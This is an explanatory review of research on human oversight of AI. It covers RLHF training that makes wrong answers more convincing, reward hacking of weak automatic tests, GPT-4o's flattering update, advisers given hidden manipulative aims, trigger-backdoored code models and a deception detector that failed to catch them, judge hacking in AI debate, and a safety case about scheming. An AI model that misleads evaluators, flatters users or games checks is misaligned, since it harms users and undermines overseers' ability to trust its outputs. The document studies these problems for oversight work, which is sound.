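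They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving both models the story's full text. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. After these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Accuracy stayed close to chance when the newer model was used without the full text, so access to the text accounted for much of the gain.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so they cannot say whether the remaining errors became more convincing. They also did not rerun the version with the specific reward model, though it had the same fault. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and related faults explained most of the effect.

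Wen's team defends its design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. The team argues that people with little time cannot check long documents either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on full texts.

The point about time is a fair defence of the reward model but not of the model in training. An overseer may be unable to read everything an expert AI has read, but the AI usually has the documents. The story results therefore fit a case in which the model lacks the information to answer and the reward cannot detect the right answer, so training can mainly improve persuasiveness. The programming results are better evidence of a more general problem.

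### Rewards that a computer checks

Developers now rely less on human preferences alone. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. For some work, a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program or passing a proof to a proof checker. The reward then depends on whether the answer passes, however impressive it sounds. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours bad answers, the problem is in the check and not in people's preferences.

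Faults in automatic checks can be serious. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, an automatic check rewarded a program during training if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers designed this check to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

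An automatic reward is therefore only as good as its check. Thorough tests can remove much of a model's incentive to produce answers that only look right, but weak tests miss the same errors a human reviewer would. Much professional work has no complete test, so developers still need some form of judgement to train models for it.

### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more flattering. The updated model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

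The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage of its release process, though it had discussed the risk for some time.

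Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that flattery was widespread among the 11 models they tested. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

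Three further experiments involved 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or challenged them. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the challenging one.

Yet across the experiments, people rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming models more and were 13% more likely to say they would use them again. In one experiment the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The AI label lowered trust, but the reply influenced people just as much.

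Training could strengthen a preference like this in the way Shapira and colleagues describe. However, Cheng and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiments show that the incentive exists but not how much it has shaped current systems. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of criticism rather than love of praise, though either would push a model towards agreement.

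A paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question has less at stake than someone who has just argued with a friend and may want to hear that the friend was wrong. Paid raters may still share the bias, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. But results from users do not show how strong the bias is among paid raters, and Chandna's team warns against equating the two kinds of feedback.

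Users may also like conversations that harm their judgement in less obvious ways. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found users of Anthropic's model Claude gave favourable ratings to some real conversations that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

One remedy is to add a penalty for agreement to the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. It would not remove sycophancy the model already had, and developers would need a reliable way to tell when a user's belief is false.

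### Good ratings for bad advice

The experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, gives a more direct test of what ratings miss. According to Nonalgorithmic, the version published in September 2026 found that a hidden aim shifted people's preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most people still called the advisers helpful:

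| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and known persuasion methods | 78.9% | 75.6% |

Training on the helpfulness ratings would have favoured the neutral adviser in the financial decisions. It would have barely favoured that adviser in the emotional decisions, where the one with only a hidden aim was rated almost the same. The added persuasion methods lowered the ratings but did not reliably increase the harm.

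Participants' comments would sometimes have given a developer a much clearer warning than their ratings. In an earlier version of the study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues report that 13% and 29% of participants with the two misleading financial advisers mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked, while nobody with the neutral adviser did. Suspicion was less common in the emotional decisions, where 8% and 10% of those with misleading advisers mentioned such motives, compared with 2.5% of those with the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance.

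People made hypothetical choices, without spending money or confronting a friend. All the advisers used GPT-4o, so other models might have more or less influence. The experiment shows that people can approve of advice that works against them, but because the researchers gave the advisers their hidden aims, it does not show that training on approval produces such aims.

### Persuasion without intent

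A system can become more persuasive without any intention to deceive. Some harmless flies evolved to look like wasps because birds were more likely to eat the flies that didn't. Similarly, if reviewers reject clumsy wrong answers and approve polished ones, training will make polished wrong answers more common. In the worked example, the model doesn't need to know that an answer is wrong or have any view about what the reviewer believes.

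Wen and colleagues wanted to study misleading outputs that nobody had asked for. In some earlier experiments, researchers had deliberately created misleading models, for example by training a model to write flawed programs when it saw a particular trigger. Critics of Wen's team reply that the reward model had no access to the story, which made misleading outputs so likely that the experiment resembles the deliberate kind.

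The distinction affects which safeguards will work. Wen's team tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on the deliberately flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from the team's own experiment, possibly because a model that mistakes a bad program for a good one has no internal sign of deceit. If so, a search for dishonest motives would miss errors that training had made convincing, and developers would need to check the outputs directly.

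Others worry that learned persuasiveness could become more purposeful. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, argues that training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. It suggests that this strengthens goal-directed behaviour the designers never specified. The experiments by Wen's team cannot settle the question because they measured how convincing the outputs were, not what goal, if any, the model was pursuing.

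### What human feedback gets right

Human feedback has also made models more accurate and useful, and the critique of Wen's experiment contains some of the best evidence for this. The repaired version used a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, who were not grading answers about these stories. Training on its scores still raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. The users' preferences evidently contained enough information about quality to guide a model towards correct answers once it had the text it needed.

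The evidence from raters is also less bleak than the title of Hosking's paper suggests. Overall ratings reflected six of the ten kinds of fault studied, and the other four were too rare to reveal much. Even after withdrawing its flattering model, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Developers who ignored such ratings would lose information about unclear, irrelevant and unhelpful answers that automatic tests can't easily detect.

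These benefits depend on whether people can see what is wrong. In the worked example, correcting a plain error raises an answer's chance of approval by 60 percentage points, but correcting a polished one raises it by only 10. Plain errors disappear first as a model improves, so human feedback does least to discourage the errors that remain. If better reviewing cut the approval rate for answers with polished errors from 70% to 40%, correcting such an error would raise the chance of approval by 40 points instead of 10.

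## Helping people review better: interfaces, warnings and legal duties

If reviewers caught more of the errors in polished AI answers, they would protect the people who rely on those answers, and their ratings would give developers better training data. Designers can change what reviewers see and when they see it, employers can train and test reviewers, and lawmakers can impose legal duties. Evaluations of each remedy must consider its effect on both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI.

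### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They also tested two milder measures, which made people wait 30 seconds for the advice or press a button to see it. They call all three cognitive forcing functions.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it. It was right 75% of the time, and its mistakes came from overlooking the main source of carbohydrate. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove:

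| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also turned down more good advice. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people got about 67% of questions right with a forcing function and about 72% if they saw the advice at once.

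If differences of this size held for other systems, a forcing function would reduce total errors only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a more accurate AI, the forcing function would be worth using only if the errors it caught did more harm than the ones it added.

Deciding first did not work significantly better than waiting or pressing a button, so the benefit may come from having time to think rather than from committing to an answer. Committing also doesn't guarantee that people will keep a correct answer, since the 28 pathology experts described earlier made their own estimates first and still gave up correct ones 38 times after seeing the AI's.

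When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, though the average difference in liking was small (3.62 out of 5 with a forcing function and 3.78 with immediate advice) and could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding thinking clearly liked forcing functions less, but they also gained more from them on the full task of choosing both ingredients. If reviewers can switch forcing functions off, some of the people they help most may do so.

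The other drawback of deciding before seeing the AI's output is the time it takes. For a mammogram, it adds one reading, but a reviewer checking an agent's program this way would first have to write the program themselves.

### When explanations help

An explanation can expose bad reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer look better supported. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with a simpler aid, the AI's stated confidence. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential phrases in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer.

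On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. When the AI was wrong, an explanation of its answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by five points on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

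The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often but were no more accurate overall, since a reviewer who rejects an answer still has to find a better one. Explanations written by a person were more popular than the AI's but no more effective. Showing the AI's confidence compared well with giving explanations, partly because the researchers had adjusted the stated confidence to match how often the AI was right.

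Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that gave the right answer 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

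The line did not detectably reduce over-reliance in mazes 10 or 25 squares across, but it did in mazes 50 squares across, which are hard to solve unaided. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them step by step. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

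If one answer in five is wrong, a reviewer who spends two minutes solving each large maze will find an error about every ten minutes, while one who spends 15 seconds following a line through each will find one about every 75 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh effort against reward this way, even if not consciously. Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance in their maze tasks, which supports this view over the idea that over-reliance is unavoidable.

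The two sets of results are compatible because following a line through a maze checks the answer completely, whereas someone who sees a few highlighted phrases must still read the rest of the review. The maze experiments also guaranteed that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, but a language model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks right to a non-expert.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

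Designers can instead show reviewers the documents behind an answer, which should weaken deference by letting people judge the evidence for themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. Participants could open two documents beside each verdict and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

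Sixty-four percent of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. The tasks differed, but having the documents on the same screen probably helped.

Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts but also 35.7% of the wrong ones, so a decision to use a verdict roughly doubled the odds that it was right. In Anthropic's figures, approval of an agent's command raised the equivalent odds by only about 12%. Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so it could not measure how much the evidence improved their decisions.

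Written explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but they reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

The AI's verdicts also came with a certainty score. The researchers had balanced the claims so that this score was unrelated to accuracy. People could not have known this, and they used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

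Evidence can also persuade reviewers for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of credibility instead. In ordinary use, the AI may also choose which documents to show. A reviewer who reads two accurate documents will not learn about a third that contradicts them if the AI omits it.

### Warnings

Warnings cost almost nothing and are meant to reduce automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments about a fictitious disease. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 images, most of them had help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. Everyone then classified 25 images alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

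In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and from repeating the AI's mistake later. In the second experiment, which had 198 participants, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also reduced the bias participants acquired.

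The third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that had no AI help. The warning reduced errors, but people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

The task also suited warnings because, in the researchers' earlier work with a similar task, people performed well unaided and the AI's errors were easy to notice. A warning can make people look harder, but this will not help someone who would not recognise the error. A general warning also does not show which answers to doubt. In Holbrook's simulated life-or-death decisions, people often changed their minds to agree with a robot despite a warning about its limits. Each participant in the tissue experiments saw only 85 images, so the results do not show whether a warning still works after a reviewer has seen it every day for a year.

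### Training, planted errors and second reviewers

Researchers have proposed more ways to improve reviewers themselves than they have tested. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers what kinds of error to expect and how to notice when their own attention is fading. They also want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. A flight-simulator experiment that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1996 gives this last idea some support. People detected more failures of an automated system after doing its task by hand for ten minutes.

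Planted errors are known mistakes that an employer puts into an AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. They could reduce complacency by making errors more frequent. In the earlier example of two-minute checks, a reviewer of a very reliable AI saw an error only about every 33 hours. If the employer plants an error in every fiftieth answer, the reviewer will see one about every 100 minutes.

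Planted errors also measure attention. Anthropic used them this way in its study of permission requests, but the study did not test whether regular planted errors make people more careful. The measurement is rough for any one person. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a long-run rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. An employer must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. Reviewers who catch planted errors may still miss the kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

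A second reviewer can counter confirmation bias if they have no stake in the answer and form a view alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They read the argument independently before discussing it. Among other things, they challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024. The review took about four person-months. It had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of the problems the reviewers found would also have been found by DeepMind's own staff.

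### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. Under Article 14, the provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

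Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias but no other cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe it is the first provision of EU law to name one, and they found little in the Act's history to explain the choice. They worry that providers will treat their duty under the article as a requirement to display a notice. Automation bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls, but the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address it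 too.

Enforcement would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision seldom proves bias, since careful overseers also make mistakes. A court would probably have to rely on experts who examined the working conditions and records, such as those showing how long each decision took.

There may also be no agreed right answer. Suppose a provider treats a recruitment system as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably accept the selection. A court would struggle to tell whether that decision reflected automation bias or sound judgement.

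Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act could also encourage overseers to reject AI output too often, because it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty can change as the evidence does. They also mention testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require everywhere. One way to run such tests would be to plant errors, since the testers would then know the right answer.

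Under EU data protection law, a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on a computer's score, even if a person has the formal power to decide otherwise. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a case about credit scores. A company could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

### Whether to keep the duty

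Ben Green raised a more fundamental objection in 2022 after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, arguing that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend an unreliable tool by promising that someone will check it. They also shift blame for harm from the company that sold the tool or the officials who bought it to the reviewer who missed the error. Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

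The experiments on over-reliance support much of this argument, but there are still good reasons to keep a human overseer, including accountability. An overseer who can explain and reverse a decision is useful to a person whose benefits have stopped. Holding the overseer accountable is fair only if they have the time and authority to disagree with the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

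Another safeguard is the power to stop a system. An overseer can notice that an AI has begun to reject every applicant from one town without being better than it at judging individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals of oversight, which are taking over when a system fails, detecting its individual errors, and, hardest of all, performing better than either the person or the AI alone. Most of the discouraging evidence concerns the last two. The researchers also recommend several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might look for declining accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system.

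People may also notice errors that the system lacks the information to catch. A benefits officer may know that a flood has destroyed a claimant's records, or that a rule is producing an unintended result. Whether a decision is fair also depends partly on values, so higher accuracy does not settle the question.

These are reasons to have an overseer, but they don't justify approving an unreliable system just because it has one. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with keeping the duty.

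### Agents that wear down their overseers

A legal duty to appoint competent overseers will achieve little if the work of overseeing makes them less competent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this happens with AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer". Approval fatigue is one cause. Users also lose track of what the agent is doing, and their skills fade, as Bainbridge predicted for operators of automated systems.

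The evidence is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues drew on research into older automation and chatbots and on complaints from software developers, but did not follow any overseers over time. The colonoscopy studies show that loss of skill is hard to establish.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the work proceeds. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Both points suggest that adapting will be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

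Deciding first, reading evidence and answering questions all take effort, so requiring them for every request would worsen approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also propose reducing the number of decisions by letting an agent act alone within set limits and by grouping related actions for review. An overseer with an hour for 60 requests has one minute for each. If fixed rules can safely settle 50 of them, the overseer has six minutes for each of the other ten, which leaves time for a real check.

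Their proposals have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the AI's | Anchoring | Tested by Buçinca and colleagues on simple advice, not on agents |
| Delay the AI's output or let users choose to see it | Over-reliance | Tested in the same experiment, with similar results |
| Have software check routine matters first | Fatigue | Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did |
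| Do some of the work without AI | Loss of skill and attention | Parasuraman's experiment found better monitoring, but did not involve modern AI |
| Plant known errors | Complacency | Anthropic used one to measure attention, not to improve it |
| Limit the agent's freedom and review its actions in batches | Fatigue | Argued from earlier research |
| Schedule breaks and share long tasks between people | Fatigue | Argued from earlier research |
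| Keep reviewers separate from those who gain from approval | Poor incentives | Argued from earlier research |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | Fading attention | New and untested |
| Track whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires | Training that rewards careless approval | New and untested |

Employers could also watch for reviews getting quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or for reviewers disagreeing with the agent less often. Both signs are ambiguous, because the reviewer may have become more skilled or the agent more reliable. Planting errors of constant difficulty would help employers tell these explanations apart.

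Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff for other purposes. The monitoring may also distort the behaviour it measures, because a reviewer who knows that managers are counting rejections can reject a few harmless requests each day and approve the rest without checking them.

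## Making an expert machine's work easier to check

Researchers in scalable oversight try to change what people have to review, whereas better interfaces and training change how they review it. The researchers hope that a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger system if the system's work is presented in the right form. For example, a finance director who could never read 40,000 invoices could still check an AI's accounts if there were a reliable way to find the one invoice that matters.

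### How debate should work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to find it:

1. Two equally capable AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue for different answers to the same question.
2. They take turns, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner, so that winning arguments become more common.

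Suppose one AI says that a hospital spent £9 million on drugs last year and another says £8 million. The second AI claims that the first has overstated spending in March. They narrow the dispute to one supplier, and then to whether the hospital paid a £1 million invoice twice. The judge can settle that by checking the bank statement, without adding up the year's spending. This works because a false total must contain at least one false part, and the opposing AI wins by finding it.

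The method therefore relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and developers can train a system on the verdicts of people who know much less than it does.

Some disputes can't be settled by evidence the judge can easily check, such as a bank statement. An argument about a diagnosis may depend on a claim that only a specialist can assess, or a dishonest debater may make an argument so tangled that the judge can't follow the rebuttal. Debaters could also exploit the judge's biases. As with training on human ratings, they could learn whatever wins, such as giving long speeches or flattering the judge's beliefs. Researchers call this judge hacking.

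Mathematical proofs show that some forms of debate protect an honest debater against a dishonest one with far more computing power. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these proofs treat the human's judgements as correct by definition. The paper instead allows for mistakes, using upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these two kinds of error together let a false claim pass 30% of checks. If the mistakes are independent, the claim will pass five checks in a row about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But repeating the check may not help if the judge misses the false claim because of a fixed bias.

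### Style and verdicts

Liu's team tested whether debate protects judges from rhetoric. AI systems debated four short detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as relying on an early piece of information, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or speaking at greater length. Each of 369 people then judged one debate without having read the story.

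These styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Switching the style from one side to the other would therefore move verdicts by about 17 points. The effect of each style on its own was too uncertain to establish. Some of the influence may have been justified, because the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason.

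The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a biasing style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them resist it, but people who already disliked an argument may also have been quicker to call it biased.

Liu and colleagues selected the manipulated debates for persuasiveness, keeping only those that swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also told the debaters which styles to use, so the experiment does not show that training would produce those styles.

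Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The two in which the truth came first may have been easier. More worryingly, the average of the two figures is about 52%, barely better than a coin flip. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the debates may still have helped a little.

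### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Earlier trials had been more encouraging. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a text that the debaters could see but they could not. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

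Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judges could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains came from giving the judge evidence it could not otherwise see, rather than from better checking.

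The early comparisons also favoured debate because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes such a consultant will be right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chose, so if the AI is 90% accurate, the same judge will be right 90% of the time. A debate that leaves judges 75% accurate would therefore look better than assigned consultancy but worse than open consultancy. Open consultancy is closer to what overseers face, since an AI that drafts a contract or reads a scan normally offers its own answer.

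In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Accuracy barely changed with consultancy (61.4% before and 60.0% after), but the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side.

The trial's detailed results show that people gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and about 37% where it argued for a falsehood. If they had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been:

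0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 79%

That is nine points better than debate. Consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time. The real figure for open consultancy could be higher if people learned to trust an adviser with a good record, or lower if an AI's own mistakes are more convincing than the ones researchers assign to it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

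The rise is less impressive than it sounds because the debate group started below 50%, so its score would also have risen if people had ignored the debate and guessed at random. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, but this could be due to chance, since the percentages imply that the groups had only about 92 and 80 people.

Carro's team also gave AI models pairs of statements from the same collection. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Someone who copied either model would probably have done far better than the people who read the debates. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which put them at a disadvantage, but a good method of oversight should work even when the overseers start out mistaken.

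Neither trial tested debate against open consultancy. The closest human evidence comes from the chat experiment by Recchia's team, where people who first read an argument for each answer were no more accurate than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* notes that Kenton's team also found open consultancy hard to beat reliably. The human evidence therefore supports using debate to correct some false beliefs, but does not yet show that debate is better than accepting a good AI's answers.

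Carro and colleagues did find two ways to make debate more useful. Combining people's separate verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, produced 65% accuracy, whereas having people discuss their verdicts added nothing. Across the debate groups, judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An organisation could use judges' confidence to decide which cases to send to a specialist.

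### One critique instead of a debate

Elasky's team did use open consultancy as the baseline, but only with AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, another copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

In three of the five pairings of models, the critic raised the judges' score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Judges in these pairings approved fewer incorrect solutions and rarely rejected more correct ones. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings.

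Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising errors and if the judge checks what it says. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking after seeing a critique. They took the critic's word, which is another case of deference to authority. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so their effects can't be separated.

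Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this holds for people, a reviewer could read one independent critique instead of a long debate, which would take much less attention.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but flaws in their own work were harder to point out. AI critics sometimes invent problems, so the reviewer has to check the critique as well as the answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people working with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2024 for finding bugs in code, did no better than CriticGPT alone.

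### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain's team at Google DeepMind looked for a way to check facts more accurately than an AI working alone. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, an AI checker that searched the web judged factual accuracy correctly 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time.

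These averages hide how useful the people were on the sentences where the AI was most likely to be wrong. The AI's confidence scores matched its accuracy fairly well. On the 280 sentences with the lowest scores, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

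The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Errors fell from about 236 with the AI alone to about 167.

This is a harder test than the debate trials, because the reviewers had to improve on an AI that was usually right. They succeeded by reviewing only about 15% of the sentences, the ones where they had something to add. This result fits the earlier finding that people and AI do best together when each handles different parts of the work.

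This method can only improve accuracy so far, though, because nobody reviews the sentences the AI is confident about. The figures imply that it made about 125 mistakes in those sentences, so even perfect human checking of the rest would have left overall accuracy at about 93.5%. If a model's most dangerous errors are confident ones, dividing the work this way will miss them.

As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards the AI's answer made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement changes over time, so an employer would have to keep testing it.

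### Do AI judges escape the problem?

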